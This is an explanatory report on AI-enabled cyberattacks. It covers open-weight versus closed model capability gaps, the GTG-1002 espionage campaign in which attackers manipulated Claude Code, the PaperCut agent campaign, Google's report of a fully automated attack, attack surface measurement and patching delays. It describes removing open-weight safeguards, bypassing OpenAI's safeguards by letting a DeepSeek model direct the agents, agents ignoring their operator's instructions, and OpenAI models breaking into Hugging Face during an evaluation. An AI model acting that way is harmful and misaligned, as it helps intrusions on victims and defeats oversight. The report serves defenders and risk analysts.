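Hughes and colleagues provide good evidence about common, high-volume crime, but they did not study states or serious organised crime groups, and they published in March 2026, before the strongest current agents existed. Their findings are also consistent with part of Zhuo and colleagues' argument, because a service that sells everyone the same attack does not supply experts to study each victim. Skilled labour was probably not the main limit on the total amount of cybercrime, but it is more likely to have been the main limit on how many organisations faced a tailored attack.

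Other limits remain even if expert labour becomes almost free. If that labour makes up half the cost of a criminal operation, eliminating it only halves the total. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, or turning the proceeds into money the criminal can safely spend, among the tasks that make cybercrime hard to scale. AI can help with the paperwork, but a gang that collects ten times as many ransoms also has to launder ten times as many payments, a limit that doesn't apply to attackers who want destruction rather than money.

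Attackers also need servers, hosting, payment services and often infected machines. They can rent these, but if automation lets every gang expand at once, the gangs compete for the same resources. Hughes and colleagues expect this competition to limit their growth. It would do less to limit an intelligence agency that owns its infrastructure.

AI's effect on the fear of arrest is harder to assess. AI does not remove the risk to the person who collects the money, and more attacks give the police more evidence. But fear of arrest was already a weak limit on some of the most active groups, because they operate in countries that tolerate them.

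Most people do not want to do serious harm. Suppose that one person in a thousand would launch a destructive attack if they could. If AI raised the number of capable people from 1,000 to a million, the number of willing and capable attackers would rise from one to 1,000. AI could therefore make destructive attacks much more common without changing anyone's motives. The increase would be smaller in practice because some willing people can already hire help. Technical skill also becomes a worse guide to who is dangerous, as Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic argue from their analysis of 832 accounts in an investigation of AI-enabled attacks.

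### Who can use the most capable models

AI lowers the skill, labour and cost an attack needs only for people who can access a capable model. A company that keeps its model's weights private can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use it and ban those who misuse it. There is some evidence that these measures work. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly used mainstream AI products, and that the safeguards on those products were helping to limit new kinds of harm.

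Strict safeguards also obstruct defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities and test exploits. Some companies therefore offer their most capable or least restricted models only to vetted users. In June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

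AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can run an open-weight model on private systems where its developer cannot monitor them, and can remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after release. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time between when a new attack capability first appears and when anyone can use it without restrictions.

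In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was about 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on cyber ranges. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests to reach a similar estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

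The latest estimate, from December 2026, is that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, with a closed model from June. On a small simulated company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model solved Zero Energy. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

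A gap of a few months is significant. AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long. But many organisations need much longer than that to replace old systems. Irregular was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear in the first half of 2027, which fits NCSC's forecast.

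Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute about restricting access irrelevant. He takes a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think these capabilities can be kept from malicious users. He is probably right about the long run, but he undervalues the months of delay that restricting access can provide, when vetted defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

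Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to an AI company. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly covered only certain closed models.

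## What attackers have done with AI so far

Tests show what AI systems can do when researchers tell them to attack. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from AI developers and security firms, which publish accounts of cases they have caught. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the reported cases went from AI assisting a hacker to an attack that Google calls fully automated. The accounts contain much less information about the damage than about the AI's role.

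### The espionage campaign of 2025

Until 2025, attackers used AI mainly to save time. In early November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that some attackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI to alter its own behaviour while it ran.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed a case in which AI did far more. The company had noticed suspicious activity in September and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group manipulated Anthropic's agent Claude Code into trying to infiltrate about 30 targets around the world. Most of the attempts failed, but the group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

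Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic later reported that Claude explored the victims' networks, exploited a vulnerability, stole credentials and used them to reach other systems, deciding for itself what to try next. It also adapted to unexpected systems. The human operators set the overall direction and controlled the final download of the stolen data. The known harm is the theft of information, including tens of thousands of a victim's internal records. There is no public estimate of the cost.

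The 80–90% figure is the share of the labour that AI did. People did the rest, which included making the most consequential decisions. If an attack cannot proceed without those decisions, the number of people available to make them still limits how many victims a group can handle. But that limit is much looser when each victim takes little of an operator's time, which helps explain how one group could pursue 30 organisations at once.

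In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by more than 30 governments, stated that nobody had reported an AI carrying out an attack from start to finish without human involvement. This was consistent with the GTG-1002 case, in which people played a part, and with a Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) report from the same month. Google's main finding was that in the last quarter of 2025, AI had made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

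By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". It also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google thinks it may have found the exploit before anyone could use it.

### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases do not show what most attackers do with AI. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Guru and colleagues excluded other accounts banned in that period because they did not have enough detail to classify what the users did. The sample therefore probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily or were investigated closely, so its percentages may not hold for attackers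 in general.

The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the individual actions and matched them to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. A technique is a specific method of achieving one of the catalogue's tactics, such as hiding malicious code to evade defences. They found 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue then in use.

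Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically. The last 30 were for the actual or potential consequences. Claude graded the users' technical skill based on their prompts and their use of tools.

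Risk factors are usually multiplied, but these parts are deliberately added together. Guru and colleagues give the example of someone who has used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would give this person a score of zero, and Anthropic wants to catch such people early. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an increase in the average score cannot be converted into an increase in expected loss.

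The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The make-up of a selected group of accounts is poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be true.

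Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to write malware and 65% to disguise malicious files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Over the year, use shifted somewhat from preparation towards this later stage of an attack.

| Use of AI | Change in occurrences between the two halves of the year |
|---|---|
| Finding valid accounts inside a network | +8.9% |
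| Copying data out automatically | +6.2% |
| Phishing (tricking people with fake messages) | −8.6% |
| Developing malware and other tools | −12% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this shift as a main finding because work inside a network used to require technical knowledge that many attackers lacked. Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the longer analysis, where they call the shift "subtle" and report that the most common techniques, and how often they were used, changed little. The shift also looks too small to explain all of the rise in risk scores.

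### Why the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger

Security teams often judge attackers partly by how many techniques they use, because each technique takes time to learn and someone who uses many is probably an expert or belongs to a well-funded team. AI makes this inference less reliable because it can supply techniques the user has never learned.

In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques a user employed was a poor indicator of skill or risk. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than that.

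This is good evidence that counting the techniques each one used would be a bad way to rank these 832 accounts, but weaker evidence that AI caused the problem. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. They have no comparable data from that time, so the count may never have worked as well as security teams assumed.

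The stage at which an attacker used AI was a better indicator of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as closely associated with high risk. Some of this association may come from the scoring method, which treats work inside a network as especially risky. If more attackers start to use AI for lateral movement, it will no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones.

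Guru and colleagues expect the best indicator to be the software that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one campaign, GTG-1002, which had such software. ATT&CK had no categories for this kind of automation, so the 13,873 observations could not include it. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add some.

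### Hundreds of agents against PaperCut

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. No attacker directed them, so the incident is evidence about the control of AI systems rather than their misuse.

The next major case of misuse involved PaperCut's print management software, which schools, offices and libraries use. On 27 August, PaperCut issued emergency patches for vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, another attacker, who probably spoke Russian, began attacking organisations that had not yet installed the patches. The security firm GreyNoise, which runs a network of decoy systems to observe attackers, had been tracking one of this attacker's servers since early July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

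AI agents helped develop the exploits, tested them on a practice network and then ran the attack. At one point the system found and fixed a bug in its own tools. The attacker went from an empty folder to the first real break-in in just under four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of the following day, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify and some that it could not.

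| How far the attacker got | Number of installations |
|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 |
| Collected login credentials | 280 |
| Collected secrets belonging to the operating system or wider network | 147 |
| Gained full administrative control of the network | 12 |

GreyNoise concludes that ordinary precautions still work against AI agents. In at least one case, a commercial firewall stopped the attack. The small number in the last row is less clear evidence, because the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in, and some victims went days without further action. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. Some of the other 428 networks may have been well protected, and in others the attacker may not have tried to gain full control.

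In each of the 12 networks under full control, the attacker copied the organisation's stored credentials. What happened next is unknown. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to other criminals. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut by other attackers have led to extortion.

The agents used OpenAI's Codex to organise their work, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek directed them, so the safeguards in OpenAI's own models were no obstacle. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but at least 20 of the compromised installations were in countries on that list. GreyNoise does not know why. Criminals often avoid attacking countries whose police could arrest them, and an agent that ignores such instructions could do damage its operator did not want.

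The PaperCut evidence is unusually strong because two firms observed the campaign separately. SC Media reports that the security company Blackpoint recovered some of the attacker's files from a directory left open to the internet. The files showed how the attacker worked with AI, so investigators did not have to guess from the speed or style of the attack.

### Google's report of a fully automated attack

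Google published two more reports that autumn. The September report described a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud system, then to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials. The operation took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Gizmodo reported that many of the attackers in the September report had direct ties to America's geopolitical rivals.

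In the November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from simple prompts to multi-agent frameworks. These programs coordinate several AI agents, which divide up a long task and keep working without a person directing each step. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both state-backed groups and criminals had adopted them to speed up intrusions with many stages.

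Google says Russian-speaking hackers used an AI system to run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) also describes criminals' AI agents breaking into systems without human help.

The International AI Safety Report's statement was therefore out of date nine months after its publication. In Google's finding, "fully automated" means that no person was needed during the attack. People still built or obtained the system, decided to use it and stood to benefit from it. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, an operator had to take part at a few important moments for each victim. Without that requirement, the number of attempts depends on computing power and money rather than on the operators' working hours.

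Otto also reports that the automated tools traded stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces, which agrees with Irregular's tests of evasion. Such traces are much more useful to organisations that monitor their networks around the clock than to schools with no security staff. Educational institutions accounted for 204 of the 440 installations in the PaperCut campaign.

### The limits of incident reports

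Each organisation that reports on AI misuse sees only part of it. Anthropic can study how people use Claude, but not how a criminal uses an open-weight model on a private server. The PaperCut attacker would probably not have appeared in Anthropic's data. Google sees more because it combines data on its Gemini models with its own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business, but it still mostly learns about attacks on organisations that call for help.

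Trends in known misuse are hard to interpret. Anthropic has added safeguards to its most capable models that block, in real time, requests for things like ransomware. If these drive criminals to other models, misuse of Claude will fall even if AI-enabled crime does not. Better detection could also increase the number of known cases while the true number stays the same.

Publicly known cases are a biased sample of how attackers use AI. Investigators are more likely to catch attackers who are careless, such as one who leaves files in an open directory, or whose tools generate a lot of detectable activity. Skilled attackers who use AI sparingly or run it on their own machines are more likely to escape notice, so the record may understate what the best attackers do with AI. It may also exaggerate how often attackers use AI, because AI developers and security firms attract customers and attention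 by publicizing striking cases.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Anthropic had direct evidence in its records of what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, though outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of them. In other cases, investigators have only the code or the pattern of an attack and must infer from it whether AI was involved. Google, for example, said only that it "believed" an attacker had used AI to develop the zero-day exploit in May.

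An attacker's use of AI does not prove that AI made a difference. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that we can now assume all attackers use AI in some capacity and have benefited from it. If he is right, "AI-enabled" describes almost every attack, including many that would have happened anyway. No incident report can show what the same attacker would have done without AI. In the PaperCut case, the most likely difference is in speed and labour. Human hackers had exploited the company's software before, but one person could hardly have worked on hundreds of networks at once.

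### Have attacks or losses increased?

There is no good public evidence so far that AI has measurably raised the total number of cyberattacks or the losses from them. The reports from Anthropic, GreyNoise and Google describe particular campaigns and changes in attackers' methods, and do not measure the total number of attacks.

The lack of a visible increase in attacks is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the available statistics could easily miss an increase. GreyNoise counted 59 compromised PaperCut installations in the United Kingdom. About 612,000 British businesses had a breach or attack in the year covered by the government's 2025 survey. Even if all 59 installations belonged to different businesses and none would otherwise have been counted, the campaign would have raised that total by only about 0.01%. It would take thousands of similar campaigns to clearly change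 the survey's results, and the 2025 edition came out before any of the campaigns described here.

Losses are even harder to track. Victims often keep attacks quiet, and losses may become clear only months later, when a criminal uses or sells the stolen credentials. Totals also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as police action against a large ransomware gang. To isolate AI's effect, analysts would need consistent records from many companies, over several years, of how attackers used it.

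The incidents show that AI attacks happen outside laboratories and that attackers can now reach hundreds of organisations within two days. They do not support any particular figure for the resulting loss. The most serious possibility, a single attack that disables thousands of organisations at once, would not show up in annual totals until it happened.

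## How much of a network attackers can reach

AI agents broke into 440 PaperCut installations within two days because the owners had not installed the patches and the attacker could reach the software from outside. Patches only help against known flaws, but taking a system off the internet protects it from direct outside attack even if it has undiscovered flaws. Risk analysts therefore need to measure what attackers can reach as well as how many flaws there are.

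### A formal definition of attack surface

Researchers used to compare the security of programs mainly by counting bugs or reported vulnerabilities. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting opportunities for attack instead. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this idea into a formal definition. In their version, a system's attack surface has three parts:

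- methods, the pieces of the program that receive data from outside or send data out
- channels, such as network connections, through which outsiders communicate with the program
- untrusted data, meaning stored items such as files that both the program and an outsider can use

Manadhata and colleagues call a simple count of these items "misleading" because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. They weight each item by a ratio:

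contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes it over gains those privileges. The attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first acquire. The attack surface is then three totals, one each for methods, channels and data.

Suppose the food distributor's order system has a public order form and an administrator's console. The form scores 2 for damage and 1 for effort, so it contributes 2. The console scores 10 for damage, but it requires an administrator's login, so it scores 5 for effort and also contributes 2. If someone removes the login requirement, the console's effort score falls to 1 and it contributes 10. The total rises from 4 to 12, although there are still two ways in.

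A large attack surface means that an attacker could use whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage, but it does not mean that the program has many vulnerabilities. The measure is meant for comparing similar systems, and Manadhata and colleagues tried it on two email servers and two file-transfer programs. They included technical damage but not financial loss, so their totals cannot be used directly to estimate expected annual loss.

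Later researchers have used the term "attack surface" loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works and found that 71% neither defined the term nor cited a definition. It also found 48 different definitions. Some cover every way into a system, some only the vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach, and some include the defences.

Whether patching reduces the attack surface can depend on the definition. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) measures the attack surface by the number of active vulnerabilities, so patching reduces it. Under the 2007 definition, a patch usually leaves the attack surface unchanged because the way in is still there. A company that says it has halved its attack surface may therefore have disconnected half its systems or only fixed half its known flaws.

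### Inventories and internet-wide counts

The 2007 method requires a program's source code, which companies rarely have for software they buy, so they use rougher measures. The simplest is an inventory of machines, software, accounts and connections. An inventory can cover internal systems and record what each one does, but it only includes what somebody thought to list. Cheek (2026), in *427 or 4 Devices?*, explains that contractors often install mobile-network routers at industrial sites without anyone adding them to the inventory, so the operator may not know that outsiders can reach these routers.

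Commercial services scan the internet from the outside by sending queries to addresses and recording what responds. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) used one of these services to count 68,243 exposed industrial devices worldwide (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*). The security company Bitsight put the figure at about 180,000 (Umbelino, *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*).

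Differences in method can easily produce gaps of this size. Adrian Cheek, of the security company Flare, searched for exposed industrial devices in Britain in two reasonable ways. He got 427 results when he searched for anything that responded in a common industrial protocol, but four when he searched for devices whose responses identified them as particular products. The counts differ because a device can respond correctly without identifying its product.

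Cheek then counted more broadly and found 564 British systems after removing decoys and other results that did not belong, which made up 45% of the original total. Worldwide, that share was about 17%, so a single correction factor would not work for every country.

Counts of one manufacturer's exposed controllers in the United States ranged from 1,610 to 3,891 between April and August 2026. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, found that about a third of the matching addresses belonged to mobile-network modems with a controller behind them. About half the devices were not always online, so a one-day scan could miss many. If the count falls from one month to the next, owners may have disconnected their equipment, or some links may only have been down.

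### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps where an intruder could go after getting in, which inventories and scans do not show. Each point is a position that an attacker could hold, such as control of a particular machine, and each arrow is a possible step to another position. Analysts can compare routes by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each one. If an attacker has a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of reaching the distributor's order database through a manager's laptop and a 27% chance (0.3 × 0.9) through the maintenance firm's connection, the company should probably secure the maintenance connection first.

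Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, tested two methods on a reconstruction of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. That attack caused the first confirmed blackout due to a cyberattack, which lasted about three hours and affected up to 225,000 customers of three regional companies. One method, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, trained AI agents to search for the most promising attack sequences. The other, from Aalto University in Finland, calculated how risk spread through an attack graph. The researchers report that both methods identified the documented route of the 2015 attack.

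They then used the attack graph to see how much the expected impact would fall if each machine in turn were perfectly secure. A few control-system machines accounted for most of the possible reduction. A company that fixed its machines in order of vulnerability count would have started with an engineering workstation, which had 170 known vulnerabilities, about twice as many as any other machine. Securing it made no difference to the final outcome because it was not on any route to the attacker's goal.

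The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. The grid company's real network plan was not public, so the researchers built a simplified version from incident reports and used it for both methods. They also restricted the AI agents to techniques associated with the group blamed for the attack. Both methods modelled the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, but the incident record describes phishing, access to servers that held staff credentials, and a badly configured firewall. At most, the methods reproduced the attackers' route through the network, not the techniques they used. A better test would use a network whose history the researchers did not know.

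Yun and colleagues object more generally that attack graphs describe a network at a single moment. Organisations constantly add devices and connections, and each one can create a new route.

### What makes the attack surface larger

Industrial equipment is a particular concern. Water utilities, factories and power companies use small computers called controllers to operate machinery such as pumps and circuit breakers. Engineers designed these controllers mainly to be safe and reliable, and some common industrial protocols do not check who is sending a command. That mattered less when the equipment had no outside connections. Once a company connects it to the office network, an intruder who gets into an office computer may be able to reach the machinery too.

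Much of this equipment is also old. Rodda and Mavroudis found devices running outdated software with critical vulnerabilities that had been public for years. They suspect that owners do not want to interrupt operations to install patches. Once equipment passes its support date, the manufacturer usually stops issuing patches, and the owner has to replace the equipment, isolate it or accept the risk.

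TechRadar's *Why OT security needs exposure management* reports that 40% of 270 organisations assessed had industrial equipment insecurely connected to the internet. Among nearly a million devices, 12% had an unpatched vulnerability known to be exploitable. The figures come from a security vendor, and its sample may not be typical.

Remote access lets a contractor fix a pump without driving to it, but it also gives attackers another way in. Cheek's British count included 26 controllers, 110 mobile-network routers and 273 building-automation systems, which run things like heating and lighting. A company that looks only for exposed controllers will miss most of what outsiders can reach. In August 2026, US agencies warned utilities about contractors with remote access to controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*.

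Organisations also lose track of what they own. A router or test server can keep running for years after the person who installed it has left. Cloud services make it easier to lose track, since an employee can create an account or a server in minutes without buying any equipment. Yun and colleagues cite cloud services as one reason operators often do not know how large their own attack surface is.

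AI agents have recently added to what attackers can reach. An agent needs access to files, databases or other programs to do useful work, and many agents get it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP servers give agents tools, some of which can run commands on a computer. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% had no OAuth layer, a common way to control access. Some of these may have had other protection, but the paper also found 687 tools that could run system commands with no access controls.

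These servers are hard to keep track of. In the same study, 41.6% disappeared between scans about three days apart, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Internet-wide searches can also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). Employees may also install agents without telling the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that an MCP server on an employee's computer runs with that employee's permissions, so an attacker who takes control of it could do much of what the employee can.

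### Why the number of exposed systems says little about catastrophe

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* that attackers knocked out industrial controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in July 2026. The FBI and EPA (2026), the US federal police and environmental regulator, said in a notice that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, some of which degraded water operations. Cheek found no software vulnerability to patch in these attacks. The attackers got in because the controllers could be reached from the public internet.

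The harm was limited. One Minnesota city briefly lost its well and water treatment plant. Michigan officials said all nine affected systems in the state were operating safely, according to KXXV's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). In Britain that month, a cyberattack shut down a small power generator for four days, but the government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

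The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off up to 225,000 customers by disrupting only three companies. The number of systems attackers compromise is a poor guide to the damage, because only a few exposed systems control services that many people depend on. If a country had 10,000 exposed heating controllers that could each cause $1,000 of damage, and five exposed power control centres that could each cause $1 billion, the heating controllers could cause $10 million of damage in total and the control centres $5 billion.

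| Action | Exposed systems remaining | Potential damage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,005 | $5.01 billion |
| Disconnect 9,900 heating controllers | 105 | About $5 billion |
| Disconnect the five control centres | 10,000 | $10 million |

The first campaign would reduce the count by 99% and the potential damage by only 0.2%. The second would hardly change the count but would remove almost all of the potential damage.

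This simple sum leaves out ways that unimportant devices can matter. An attacker may use one as a stepping stone, as when a cheap modem gives access to a controller at a pumping station. Thousands of devices with the same flaw can cause correlated losses. The damage also depends on whether staff can run the service by hand and how soon they can restore it.

A better measure would weight each system by the service it controls and the routes that lead to it. Outside researchers cannot produce one from scans alone, because scans generally do not show whether a controller runs a city's water supply or a garden fountain. Cheek could link only 11 of the 564 British systems to a named organisation. Operators know much more, but a government would have to collect the information from thousands of them and keep it secret, because a list of the most important exposed systems would be very useful to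 an attacker.

### How segmentation limits a breach

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a breach in one part does not give the intruder access to the rest. The Purdue model, a common plan for industrial sites, arranges systems in levels. Machinery and sensors are at the bottom, followed by the controllers, the operators' screens, the systems that manage the whole site, and the office network at the top. Firewalls between the levels can then allow only the connections the work requires.

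Segmentation can greatly reduce risk without changing the number of exposed systems. Suppose an intruder in the distributor's office network has to pass two barriers to reach the warehouse controls and has a 20% chance of passing each one. The chance of reaching the controls is then 4%, whereas an undivided network would have no barriers to pass. But the chance is only this low if the barriers fail independently. If the same stolen administrator password opens both, the chance is 20%.

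Rodda and Mavroudis warn against relying on a single outer barrier. Companies often do this because securing old industrial devices individually is expensive, but once an intruder gets through, the devices behind it have almost no defences of their own. In the Ukrainian attack, a misconfigured firewall let the attackers reach the control systems. Attackers can also bypass every barrier above a controller through a contractor's modem attached directly to it.

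Segmentation also makes an attack easier to contain once it has begun. Staff at the American water plants isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. Internal barriers are less certain to hold against the newest AI models, given GPT-6.2 Astra's success inside the hardened Zero Energy network.

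### AI and the end of obscurity

An exposed device used to get some protection from being one of millions. A scan could find it, but someone still had to work out what it was and whether it was worth attacking. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how scanning services now use machine learning to sort images from exposed screens and cameras, which used to take manual work or produce many false matches. This matters especially for industry, because control screens are often among the exposed systems.

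AI agents could extend this from sorting images to examining each system. If an expert charged $50 per device, examining all 68,243 devices in Rodda and Mavroudis's count would cost about $3.4 million. At a hypothetical 10 cents per device for an AI agent, it would cost less than $7,000.

By reducing the work needed to examine systems, AI makes it more likely that somebody will find and use an existing opening. This does not enlarge the attack surface as Manadhata and colleagues define it, because their "effort" refers to the access rights an attacker needs, not hours of work. Obscurity adds no protection to a controller with no route from the internet, so losing that obscurity does not make the controller more vulnerable.

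Automated examination of a network is not always accurate. In the AgentCyberRange tests, AI systems often overlooked parts of the attack surface and set off decoys. Cheek found that decoys can look more like industrial equipment than real equipment does, because their makers give them so many recognisable features. An automated search that ranks targets by those features could put the decoys first.

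Defenders can also use AI to search for their own forgotten devices and, unlike outsiders, can ask contractors what they installed. Cheek advises operators to check on more than one day, because a check will miss any device whose link is down at the time.

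## The race between patching and exploitation

Some systems have to stay reachable from outside, so their safety depends on fixing flaws before attackers use them. A flaw usually begins as a mistake in code, and it may go unnoticed for years. A well-meaning researcher who finds it normally tells the software's maintainers in private. They check the report, then write, test and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch, and attackers can still use the flaw on any machine without it.

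Some attackers exploit a flaw as a zero-day, before a patch exists, and others study the patch to work out what was wrong with the old version. Researchers therefore usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days after discovering it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If a patch comes out sooner, they wait about 45 days from its release so that users have time to install it.

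Delays can occur before a flaw is discovered, while maintainers prepare the patch, and while users install it. The installation delay is the easiest to measure, because security companies can see which of their customers' machines still have the flaw.

### How fast organisations install patches

The 2026 edition of the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the cases where Verizon knew the method, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide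 DBIR finds* (2026).

Verizon also studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of such flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws they had, down from 38% in 2024. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched, according to Culafi (2026), in *Verizon DBIR*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

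The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses them differently. It counts "instances", roughly one flaw on one machine, and follows them from the day CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Four weeks later, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of a fix in the near term.

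| Measure | How it is measured | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exploitation (Google) | Mean time from the release of a patch to the start of exploitation | −7 days |
| Time to patch (Verizon) | Median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it fully | 43 days |
| Open after four weeks (Qualys) | Share of instances, counted from CISA's listing | 35% |
| Untouched (Verizon) | Share of catalogued flaws that organisations did not address | 16% |
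| Long tail (Qualys) | Share of instances with no near-term prospect of a fix | 9% |

The last two rows come closest to showing the share that is never patched. Verizon's 16% probably overstates it, since an organisation that did nothing about a flaw in 2025 may still fix it later.

Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair, while Verizon's figure is 43 days. The two figures most likely measure different things. A company with 500 affected laptops might fix the typical laptop in 9 days but need 43 days to fix them all. An attacker may need only one unpatched laptop, so the longer figure is the better guide to risk.

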